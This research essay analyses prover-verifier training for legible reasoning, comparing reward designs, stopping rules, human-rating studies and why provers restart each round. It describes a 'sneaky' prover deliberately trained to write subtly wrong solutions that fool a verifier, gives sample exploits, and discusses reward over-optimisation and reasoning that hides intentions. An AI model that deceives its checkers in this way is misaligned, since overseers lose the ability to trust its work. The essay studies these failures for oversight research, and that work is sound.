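A pair with $s=0$ adds the same constant whatever the scores are, so the verifier learns nothing from comparing two correct solutions or two incorrect ones. This is another reason to balance the mixture, since half of all random pairs contain one of each kind when half of the solutions are correct, but only 18% do when 90% are correct.

The term with $\lambda$ centres the scores. The comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so a verifier could add 10 to every score on one problem and subtract 10 from every score on another without changing the comparison part of the loss. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) handles the same ambiguity by requiring all the scores to sum to zero. Kirchner and colleagues instead penalise the square of each score. If the same constant is added to every score on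 a problem, this penalty is smallest when the constant makes the scores average zero.

The penalty also limits the gap between the scores. Without it, a verifier that already ranks a pair correctly could always lower its loss by widening the gap. With $\lambda$ at 0.005, the value Kim and Lee use in their own verifier loss, the gap that minimizes the loss for a single pair is about 4.5 points.

Training fits only the differences between scores, so even a centred score isn't a probability. A score of 2, for example, doesn't mean that the solution has a $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, chance of being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a separate calibration step for any use that needs a confidence level. A verifier trained this way can rank several solutions to one problem, but someone who wants it to accept or reject a single solution still has to choose a threshold.

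Kirchner and colleagues chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience, after preliminary experiments with ordinary cross-entropy showed much the same training dynamics. Kim and Lee use cross-entropy, which trains the verifier to give a probability for each solution separately. They keep a squared penalty but write it for a score between 0 and 1, so it pulls scores towards 0, meaning rejection, instead of towards a neutral middle. The pull is tiny, lowering a score that should be 0.5 to about 0.499.

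### Training the prover

Kirchner and colleagues prompt the model in both roles for a detailed explanation that ends with a numerical answer. For the sneaky role, they add a paragraph in which they ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, present this as a study aid, and warn of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Kim and Lee tell the model in the prompt that it is playing a game against a verifier.

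The sneaky model also receives the correct answer, which is one of the changes made to speed up training. Without that answer, the model would first have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

Kirchner and colleagues update the prover with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the model. They subtract a small KL penalty from the reward, and use the default settings from ChatGPT's training for the penalty's strength and the learning rate. Kim and Lee use a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). The prover writes four solutions to each prompt, and the algorithm makes a solution more probable if its reward is higher than the average of the other three.

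### Three rewards for the same solutions

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining the verifier's score with the grade. Let $a$ be $1$ if a solution fits its role and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $V'$ be the solution's score minus the average score of its batch. A batch contains solutions to one problem in one role.

The *signed relative convincingness* (SRC) reward, which worked best, is

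$$R_{\text{SRC}}=\begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The *correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC) reward is

$$R_{\text{CGC}}=\begin{cases} V & \text{if } a=1,\\ V_0 & \text{if } a=-1,\end{cases}$$

with a penalty $V_0$ of $-2$, which in practice is below all of the verifier's scores. The simplest reward is the verifier's score alone, $R=V$, and it involves no roles.

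Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the librarian problem. One reaches 168 in clear steps and scores 2. One stops at 126 and scores 1. One reaches 168 in muddled steps and scores 0, and one arrives at 210 and scores $-1$. The average is 0.5, and subtracting it from each score gives $V'$ values of 1.5, 0.5, $-0.5$ and $-1.5$.

| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC, helpful | CGC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, sneaky |
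|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168, clear (correct) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 126 (incorrect) | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 168, muddled (correct) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 210 (incorrect) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, all three rewards are highest for the clear 168 solution. They differ most on the muddled one, which RLOO would make more probable under CGC because its reward of 0 is above the batch average of $-0.5$. Under SRC, its reward of $-1$ is below the average of $-0.25$, so it becomes less probable even though it is correct. With the score alone, the 126 solution becomes more probable, because its score of 1 is above the average of 0.5 and there is no penalty for its wrong answer.

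In this batch, SRC also breaks the theorem's condition on roles. In the helpful role, the muddled but correct solution earns $-1$ and the convincing but incorrect one earns $-0.5$. This reversal happens whenever the incorrect solution scores less than one point above the batch average. A solution further above the average earns less than $-1$, as the clear 168 solution does in the sneaky role.

Kirchner and colleagues accept this because putting convincingness first helps training converge. CGC puts the role first, in line with the theorem, but its training dynamics were worse. Putting convincingness first probably does little harm on problems the prover can solve well, because a convincing correct solution still gets the highest reward. On a problem it can't solve, a helpful prover gets the highest reward under SRC for a wrong solution that is only slightly more convincing than its average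 attempt.

SRC also departs from the theorem by making the reward depend on the rest of the batch, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues don't discuss. In the theorem, the reward depends only on a solution's own score and on whether it fits the role. If the muddled 168 solution had appeared alongside solutions that scored $-1$, $-1$ and $-2$, the average would have been $-1$, and the same text would have earned 1 instead of $-1$. Because SRC compares each solution with the prover's other attempts, the weaker ones get $-1$ even when all of them are convincing.

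SRC does have the advantage of not needing centred scores, because it compares solutions within a batch. If the verifier scored every solution to the librarian problem 5 points lower, the SRC rewards would stay the same. Under CGC, the two correct solutions in the helpful role would earn $-3$ and $-5$, while the two incorrect ones would still earn $-2$, so the prover would learn to get the problem wrong. CGC needs the centring term to keep the verifier's scores above the penalty.

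Kim and Lee still compare scores within a batch, but they first check whether each solution fits its role. They convert the scores to an unbounded scale, subtract the average, and divide by the standard deviation. A solution gets $-2$ if it breaks its role or scores below average. In the librarian batch, assuming the solver had found the right answer, the clear 168 solution would get about 1.3 in the faithful role and the other three would get $-2$ each. An incorrect solution can no longer get a higher reward than a correct one in this role, although the two can tie.

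When the solver's answer is wrong, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the faithful translator's reward for above-average scores, so a very convincing translation gets a lower reward than a mildly convincing one. But with four samples per prompt, the normalised score can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer gets more than the $-2$ given to a below-average one. This leaves the translator with some incentive to make wrong answers look plausible.

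### When does the prover stop training?

Under SRC, Kirchner and colleagues end the prover's phase when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. By then, the sneaky prover has produced incorrect solutions that the verifier can't tell from correct ones by their average score, and the next verifier needs to train on these. The rule also makes the length of the phase informative, because the prover needs more training steps to reach this point when the verifier is harder to fool.

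For CGC, they also require that fewer than 5% of the sneaky prover's solutions be correct. Training on the score alone gives them no roles to compare, so they stop when the prover's accuracy, averaged over the last 80 training steps, falls below 20%. By then the prover has learned to score well with mostly wrong answers. They take solutions for the next mixture from checkpoints throughout the phase, so that it includes correct solutions from before accuracy fell as well as incorrect ones from after.

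Some of their experiments instead ran each phase for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps. They saw no qualitative difference between these rounds and the ones that stopped early.

Kim and Lee end the phase when the sneaky translator's average score overtakes the faithful translator's, counting only problems that the solver got right. They use a moving average in which each new step has a weight of 2%, so one lucky batch can't end the phase. If this never happens, the phase ends after eight passes through the data.

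In OpenAI's account, the rounds of training end once the sneaky prover can no longer find incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Kim and Lee applied this rule when they reproduced the original game without a separate solver. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up within eight passes. Such a failure can mean that the verifier has become robust, but it can also mean that the prover is learning too slowly.

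### Why does the training need known answers?

The known answers provide the verifier's training labels. They also make it possible to balance the mixture, check whether a solution fits its role, and tell when a phase should end. If the reward is only the verifier's score, the prover's updates don't use the answers, but the labels and the stopping rule still do. Only the finished verifier can work without the answers.

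The method is restricted to problems with answers that someone can check. Kirchner and colleagues believe it would work wherever the set of possible final answers is finite, and they expect it to be less useful where reliable answers are too hard or expensive to get. For problems without trusted answers, they suggest signals such as whether several solutions agree, but leave this to future work.

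If the answer key wrongly gave 126 for the librarian problem, the helpful prover would be rewarded for the wrong solution and the sneaky prover for the right one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ChatGPT-generated problems may have wrong answers in the key. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on the generated problems had similar test accuracy to verifiers trained on the original ones, so such errors were probably too rare to matter much.

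A program uses the algebra library SymPy to compare each solution's final answer with the key, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. The program doesn't check the steps, so a solution with the right final answer counts as correct even if its reasoning is faulty.

One math problem from the Kirchner experiments shows how arbitrary grading by the final answer can be. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost. They need 2.875 gallons, so they buy 3 and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, which led to 4 gallons and $100 each, and the grader counted the solution as incorrect. If it had written 2.5, the division would still have been wrong, but rounding up would have given 3 gallons and $75 each, and the solution would have counted as correct.

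Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such cases in a small model trained only on final answers. Their annotators sorted the faults into six types. The most common was taking a step without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. In what they call a *miracle step*, the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

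Larger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had relied on faulty reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 involved unsound steps. We can infer little about ordinary problems from these rates, because the selection favoured questions that invite this kind of error.

Memorised answers may be part of the cause. Mang and colleagues had the small model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of fault. Kirchner and colleagues' prover could also be using memorised answers on some problems, because its initial fine-tuning included part of the GSM8K training set.

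In prover-verifier training, a convincing solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning earns the helpful prover the full reward, and it can enter the next data mixture labeled "correct". The verifier might still give it a low score, because faulty steps usually go together with wrong answers. But the labels don't train the verifier to reject faulty reasoning when the final answer is right.

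## Did the rounds make solutions easier to check?

Kirchner and colleagues found in a single training run that the small verifier became harder to fool over the rounds and that people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The human result is more modest than their paper's title, which claims improved legibility, might suggest. By the last round, people judged the solutions about as well as they judged those of the untrained base prover, though the prover had become more accurate.

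### The main run

The run used the SRC reward and two models from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier pretrained on about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned both models on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. OpenAI says neither model had gone through extensive post-training, the stages that turn a language model into a chat assistant. The problems were grade-school ones from GSM8K plus 100,000 from ChatGPT. Training went much the same way when Kirchner and colleagues repeated it with models that had no mathematical fine-tuning.

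Within each round, the verifier's scores rose steadily for both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, then fell slightly towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because the two roles share weights, so the same network was also learning to produce incorrect solutions. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

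Across rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps before its accuracy fell below 10%, so it took longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The shared weights could also have caused this, but separately trained attackers generally needed more steps against later verifiers too.

The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round. Every prover restarts from the base checkpoint, so accumulated practice can't explain the rise. The verifier's improvement may explain it. Longer training may also contribute, because each phase ends when the sneaky prover catches up, which takes longer in later rounds. But results were similar with fixed-length phases, so the extra training probably doesn't account for all of the rise.

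Kirchner and colleagues also measured *balanced best-of-n* accuracy, which is how often the verifier gives its top score to a correct solution when half of the $n$ solutions to a problem are correct. Picking at random would give 50%. Without the balancing, a verifier would look better simply because the prover made fewer mistakes. They drew up to 2,560 solutions per test problem to find enough correct and incorrect ones, and left out problems where they couldn't.

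The verifier's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions also rose over the rounds. Each verifier scored solutions from its own round's prover, so the gain may have come from a better verifier, a prover that wrote in a way that made mistakes easier to see, or both. Either change would improve legibility, but this accuracy doesn't measure how well the verifier would judge solutions from other sources.

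A verifier could also improve by learning to recognise which role wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics. To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess the role from the text. Its score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. So the late verifiers had much less opportunity to use this shortcut, at least in a form that a very small model could pick up.

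### How subtle did the wrong solutions become?

Some of the early exploits are obviously bad solutions. In one problem from late in round 0 (Kirchner and colleagues number the rounds from 0), John sits three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. Early in round 1, it answers a question about lemonade sales with several paragraphs on why Alex might be selling lemonade and almost no arithmetic. The verifier gave both solutions high scores.

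Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So more of each solution became sound, but it still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could find. The round 3 solution to the paint problem, with its one wrong division, fits this pattern.

Some late exploits were obvious, though. Another sample from late in round 3 concerns Bart, who burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28 and gets 75 logs from each tree. He needs 600 logs, or 8 trees. The sneaky prover gives November 11 days, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, and multiplies by 5 to get 70 logs. It then divides 70 by 75, gets 16.67, and rounds up to 17 trees. After three more rounds of verifier training, a solution with an error on nearly every line could still score well.

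The helpful prover's solutions changed less dramatically. In OpenAI's samples for the problem about Shawna's father, the base prover calculates Shawna's age as $3^2 = 9$, which is the right number from the wrong operation. By round 1 the prover restates each fact and then multiplies 3 by 3, and the round 5 solution is similar, with slightly tidier wording. These samples are hand-picked too, but they suggest that the verifier mostly rewarded spelling things out.

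### The human study

Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors to judge solutions to problems from the GSM8K test set. The solutions came from the base prover, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a comparison prover trained only for correct answers, sampled after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. For each prover and problem, they took at most one correct and one incorrect solution, and they excluded problems that had only correct or only incorrect solutions.

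The contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each whole solution was valid, not just its final answer, and had to guess if time ran out. They couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. The sample task asks for the total weight of a container with five animals in it, and the proposed solution adds up six numbers one at a time in a single long line, so 45 seconds isn't much time to check it.

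Each contractor saw a random selection of solutions from each prover, balanced between correct and incorrect ones. Contractors were paid for completing tasks whether or not they judged correctly, and they got no feedback on their answers. Nobody worked more than four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person, and excluded four people whose results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

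People could reliably tell the base prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the prover trained only for correctness, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on that prover's highly optimised solutions. Accuracy dropped most on problems that this prover couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where people most need to check the answer.

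The comparison prover's solutions may have been hard to check partly because they were long. It had started to solve each problem in several ways, and at around 8,000 steps its solutions hit the maximum length and its accuracy dropped sharply. The sample at 7,000 steps was taken shortly before that drop. With only 45 seconds, people may have struggled to read to the end. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped this training earlier and kept a less accurate but more legible model, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

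People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, and by the end their results matched those for the base prover. Their accuracy must have started below that level, so the early rounds made solutions harder to judge and the later rounds reversed this. The study therefore supports the claim that this training can raise a prover's accuracy without a lasting loss of legibility, but it doesn't show that the training makes solutions easier to judge than they were before.

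I would still call this the most interesting result of the experiment, since nothing in the training refers to people.

The verifier is a small language model that learned from final answers, so the solutions it found easy to check were not guaranteed to be easy for a person in a hurry to check. Kirchner and colleagues say they were surprised that the ease of checking transferred to people.

The main study included no solutions from the sneaky prover. The incorrect solutions were accidental mistakes by the base prover, the helpful prover or the comparison prover, so nobody faced a solution written to deceive. The contractors judged the reasoning as well as the answer, but Kirchner and colleagues sorted solutions by final answer alone, so someone who rejected a right answer because of a bad step was probably marked wrong. Although there were many judgements, they all concern provers from a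 single training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

An earlier pilot did include sneaky solutions. Ten people judged them with a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over the course of a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the data. Learning would have pushed accuracy up, so it can't explain the fall, but fatigue could. Three of their plots come from this potentially flawed pilot:

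- people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions, which fell over the rounds
- people's accuracy on solutions from a run where the verifier was as large as the prover
- people's accuracy on solutions from provers trained on the verifier's score alone, which showed no significant change

In their abstract, Kirchner and colleagues present the first of these results next to the main human result, without the warning.

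### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone brings. If both accounts are right, the base prover solved roughly 40% of the problems.

The gap narrowed over the rounds, and Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic. In their set-up, the prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier then judges as an explanation. A false start or a second attempt might help the prover reach the right answer, but it could also lower the score. They suggested leaving the write-up to a second model, partly for this reason and partly for safety, since optimising a model's reasoning directly could teach it to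 hide its intentions.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tried this with Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The solver earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and they sampled 16 of its solutions to each problem for the translator to work from. They also trained a single prover by a version of the original method. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

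| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, their version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, or about one problem out of 1,024. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the design almost guarantees that accuracy is preserved. Whether the translations are easier to check is a harder question.

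There is little evidence on whether the rounds made solutions easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests that the verifier became more robust. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds but plot only these two. They did no human evaluation and rely on sample outputs, which they describe as generally shorter and more structured in later rounds. They saw little improvement in legibility in a preliminary experiment with a verifier of half a billion parameters.

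Shorter solutions aren't necessarily easier to check. The round 8 translation of the librarian problem is short partly because it leaves out the final addition. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested something close to this on a larger scale in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second of 12 models on this measure, while Gemma-3-12B, which wrote about an eighth as many tokens (686 on average), ranked seventh.

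The translator's reward also compares only final answers. The prompt asks the translator for the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't enforce this, so a translation can be a new argument for the solver's answer instead of an account of how the solver reached it. That is acceptable if the aim is only to check the answer. But the solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator then explains a wrong answer as clearly as it can. The system's value depends on whether a checker catches these errors, and Kim and Lee don't report how often the verifier does.

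The 22.3% is not a clean measure of the tax either. The single prover kept only about a quarter of the solver's improvement over the base model, compared with half in the original experiment. Kim and Lee suggest this could be because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, a limitation unrelated to separating correctness from checkability. The translator starts from a finished draft of up to 2,048 tokens. The solver also spent all its training on getting answers right, while the single prover divided its training between two roles. A fairer comparison would let the single prover reason privately before writing its proof, and would score only the proof. If most of the gap then disappeared, the translator would be unnecessary.

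### Replications and harder problems

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the human study. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, still cites Kirchner and colleagues for the finding about human raters. Kim and Lee's single prover comes closest to replicating the training. It reproduced the loss of accuracy and the helpful prover's decline late in a phase, with much smaller public models and several changes to the method.

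For code, the nearest extension is the experiment by Hammond and Adam-Day, who fine-tuned their models from scratch in each of eight rounds, following Kirchner and colleagues. They took programming problems with human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each problem, typically by changing about seven characters. Besides average accuracy, they counted the programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Most of the protocols reduced this number compared with a verifier working alone, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. But the provers discussed existing programs, so the experiment tests whether a prover helps a verifier judge code. It leaves open whether training can make a model write code that is easier to check.

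*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a relative of prover-verifier training for mathematics well beyond school problems, in which a proof generator is trained with rewards from a learned verifier. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the generator tended to label the proof correct even when the external verifier did not, so the developers also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. The training aims for better proofs and better self-assessment rather than proofs that a much weaker reader can follow.

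*Tandem training* also aims for legibility, but without a verifier that scores it. A strong "senior" model and a frozen, weaker "junior" model take turns writing the same solution, so the senior does well only if the junior can continue from what it wrote. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that this quickly suppressed jargon while the senior stayed more accurate than the junior.

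Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the idea to competition mathematics. Their junior was a frozen copy of the senior's starting model, and a coin flip after each word decided which of the two wrote the next one. The senior solved about as many problems alone as a model trained in the ordinary way for correct answers, so there was no visible legibility tax. When the two models then alternated whole reasoning steps, the pair kept 99.8% of the senior's solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model. (The score is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.)

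This makes a tax of 20 points seem less inevitable. But Jiao and colleagues caution that a pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior, for example by dividing the work or correcting each other's errors. Tandem training also has no sneaky role, so a junior that can continue a correct solution may continue a wrong one just as readily.

The underlying problem persists in newer models, though less uniformly than the school-mathematics result might suggest. Roytburg and colleagues tested 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, and found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weak models less, with a correlation of about −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness to weak models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

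## Why restart the prover from its base checkpoint?

Kirchner et al. and Kim and Lee restart the prover in every round, but neither paper explains why or includes an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes). The arguments for restarting therefore come from the structure of the game and from experiments with related methods.

Kirchner and colleagues describe their algorithm as coordinate descent, which means improving one player at a time while the other stays fixed. This doesn't explain why they restart the prover, because a prover that continued from its last weights would fit the description at least as well.

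### A response to the current verifier

In the Stackelberg game, the prover's best response depends only on the verifier it currently faces. Write $T(\pi, v)$ for the prover that results from starting at $\pi$ and training against $v$. With base checkpoint $\pi_0$ and verifier $v_k$ in round $k$, the two options are

$$\text{restart: } \pi_k = T(\pi_0, v_k), \qquad \text{continue: } \pi_k = T(\pi_{k-1}, v_k) = T\big(T(\pi_{k-2}, v_{k-1}),\, v_k\big).$$

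Apart from randomness in training, a restarted prover depends only on the current verifier $v_k$, just as the best response $\pi^*(v)$ depends only on $v$. If training continued from the previous round's prover instead, the result would also depend on all the earlier verifiers and their order.

Suppose the sneaky prover learns in round 1 to stop at 126 in the librarian problem, leaving out the last step, and the round 2 verifier learns to reject such solutions. If the same prover continued into round 2, it would start by leaving out the last step almost every time. Its quickest way to a better score may be to change the old trick slightly, for example by adding a sentence that calls 126 the total. A restarted prover starts with the base model's ordinary range of mistakes, and training reinforces whichever ones the new verifier scores highest.

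The continued prover is useful for testing whether the verifier has learned to reject the old exploit or only one wording of it, while the restarted prover is more likely to find a different weakness.

A restarted prover finds exploits that are easy to reach from the base checkpoint within one phase, so it isn't a best response to the frozen verifier. If an exploit takes 20,000 training steps to reach and each phase lasts 8,000, the restarted prover will miss it in every round. A prover that kept its weights between rounds might reach it in the third round.

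### Exploration

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the prover happens to write. Kim and Lee draw four samples per prompt. If all four earn the same reward, the prover learns nothing from that prompt except through the small KL penalty.

A prover that has settled on one exploit could plausibly take far longer than the base model to find another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base model misreads a problem in an exploitable way in 2% of its solutions. With four samples per prompt, the misreading will appear at least once on about one prompt in 13. If an earlier round has trained the prover to make one particular arithmetic slip instead, the misreading might appear in only 0.01% of its solutions, or on about one prompt in 2,500.

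Another reason to restart applies only to the two-role game, where the helpful and sneaky provers share weights. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the two provers write in clearly different styles, as they did in the early SRC rounds, their solutions stop making the verifier more robust. Restarting removes this learned difference, so the roles differ only in their prompts at the start of the next round.

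Restarting the prover isn't enough to prevent the problem. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted it when they trained with the CGC reward, and the roles still stayed easy to tell apart throughout training.

### Comparing one round with the next

The number of training steps before the sneaky prover succeeds measures the verifier's robustness fairly only if every prover starts from the same checkpoint. Suppose the prover were carried over between rounds instead of restarted, and it needed 1,000 steps in round 1 and 3,000 in round 2. The verifier might have improved, or the prover might have spent the extra 2,000 steps unlearning an old exploit. If it needed only 500 steps in round 2, its earlier training might have given it a head start.

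Restarts also make disappointing results easier to interpret. In the CGC run, the number of steps until the sneaky prover caught up fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. Since every prover started from the same weights, training in earlier rounds can't explain the fall. The verifiers may have become easier to fool, or the fall may be due to chance.

The comparison between rounds is still imperfect. The sneaky prover succeeds when its wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the helpful prover also changes during the phase. A later round can therefore take longer because the helpful prover's scores rose faster. Counting the steps until the sneaky prover reaches a fixed score on a fixed set of problems would avoid this, provided that a given score meant the same thing for every verifier.

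### The KL penalty

Restarting also makes the base checkpoint a natural fixed reference for the KL penalty. If the reference moved to the latest prover in each round, the penalty would reset to zero each time, and changes could accumulate across rounds with no penalty on their total.

At the penalty strengths used in this game, the choice of reference makes a negligible difference. If a solution became a thousand times more probable in each of four rounds, Kim and Lee's penalty on it with a fixed reference would still be only about 0.028 in the last round. A fixed reference also doesn't require a restart, because the prover can continue from its latest weights with the penalty still measured from the base checkpoint.

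### An experiment with iterated human feedback

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest direct test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the scores of a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. In the iterated version, each round gathers new choices between the latest model's responses, trains a new reward model on those choices, and then trains the language model again. The reward model corresponds to the verifier, and the language model, which the paper calls the policy, corresponds to the prover.

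Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A "gold" model with 7 billion parameters labelled the data in place of human judges, so they could track the quality of responses by the same standard as the labels.

The experiment had four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better response in each pair. A fresh reward model learned from these choices, either alone or combined with those from earlier rounds, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

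They compared three ways to start the policy in each round. *From SFT* restarts it from the original checkpoint, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. *Take last* continues from the previous round's policy. *Interpolation* starts between the weights with which the last round began and those with which it ended:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

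Setting $\eta = 1$ gives *Take last*, and setting it to 0 gives a restart in every round. If $d_j$ is the change in weights during round $j$, the formula works out to

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = \theta_0 + \eta\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{k-1}).$$

Interpolation therefore keeps the same fraction of every past round's change. It shrinks a harmful change but never removes it, so later training has to undo the rest.

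Restarting was the most robust choice. No other initialisation gave a better trade-off between gold score and distance from the original checkpoint than restarting with all the preference data collected so far. But the reward models for the continued policy (*Take last*) were trained on only a sample of the earlier data, so it is fairer to compare it with a restarted policy whose reward models also used sampled data. The restarted policy improved in every round, while the continued policy over-optimised again in round 2 and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4.

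Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to falling *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. After prolonged training, the policy wrote less varied text and had fewer alternatives to learn from. This fits the exploration argument, although they didn't test whether raising the entropy alone would let the policy recover.

Interpolation did better than *Take last*. Its average gold score improved steadily from round to round, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

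| Start of each round | Outcome over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | most robust, with smaller gains in later rounds |
| Interpolation | steady improvement on average, but the worst runs didn't recover |
| Latest policy | failed to recover after round 2 |

Restarting didn't eliminate over-optimisation. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four.

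Wolf and colleagues also conclude that restarting limits how much the policy can gain from continued optimisation. The evidence for this is weaker, because neither alternative overtook the restarted policy within four rounds. They suggest that interpolation might match or beat restarting after more rounds, and the larger reward model's results make this plausible.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the starting weights. With interpolation, the KL penalty was also measured from the new starting point, and presumably with *Take last* too. By the end of round 4, the continued policy had also trained for 24,000 steps, compared with 6,000 for the restarted one since its last reset.

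The latest policy also generates the responses used to train the next reward model. When two responses are nearly identical, the reward model learns little from the choice between them, so continuing to train the same policy instead of restarting it may have left later reward models with less useful data.

### Does the result apply to a sneaky prover?

The result applies most directly to the helpful prover. Like the policy in RLHF, it's the model that people want to use, and over-optimisation makes it worse. Restarting it each round prevents that damage from carrying over to the next.

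The sneaky prover is supposed to combine low true quality with a high score, so we can't tell from the continued policy's drop in gold score whether it would have made a weak attacker. It may have become stuck in one style that the new reward model rejected, or very good at writing bad responses that scored well. A test for the sneaky role would have to count how many different wrong solutions the verifier accepts and measure how much training the prover needed to find them.

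The two-role game also has protections that Wolf and colleagues' policy lacked. Known answers show when a helpful solution is wrong, and most versions of the reward penalise it even if the verifier scores it highly. Kirchner and colleagues' main run and Kim and Lee's runs also end a phase early if the sneaky prover catches up, whereas Wolf and colleagues always trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues note that early stopping matters more when the policy doesn't start from the original checkpoint. Continuing without a restart might therefore do less damage in prover-verifier training than it did in their experiment.

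On the other hand, the shared weights could make continuing worse. If the helpful prover's accuracy drops late in a round because the model is also learning the sneaky role, a restart removes that interference along with everything else the prover learned. Without a restart, the helpful prover might begin the next round prone to mistakes.

The best evidence for restarting comes from a small policy that had only one role, on a task with no right answers. That evidence makes restarting a sensible default for the helpful prover, but it doesn't show whether an attacker becomes stronger by restarting from the base checkpoint or by continuing from the previous round.

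### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

The idea of resetting a network while keeping its data predates its use with language models. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents that learn repeatedly from stored experience can overfit to what they saw first and then learn poorly from what comes later, a problem they called the *primacy bias*. To counter it, they periodically reinitialised part or all of the agent's network but kept the stored experience, so that the reset network could relearn from all of it.

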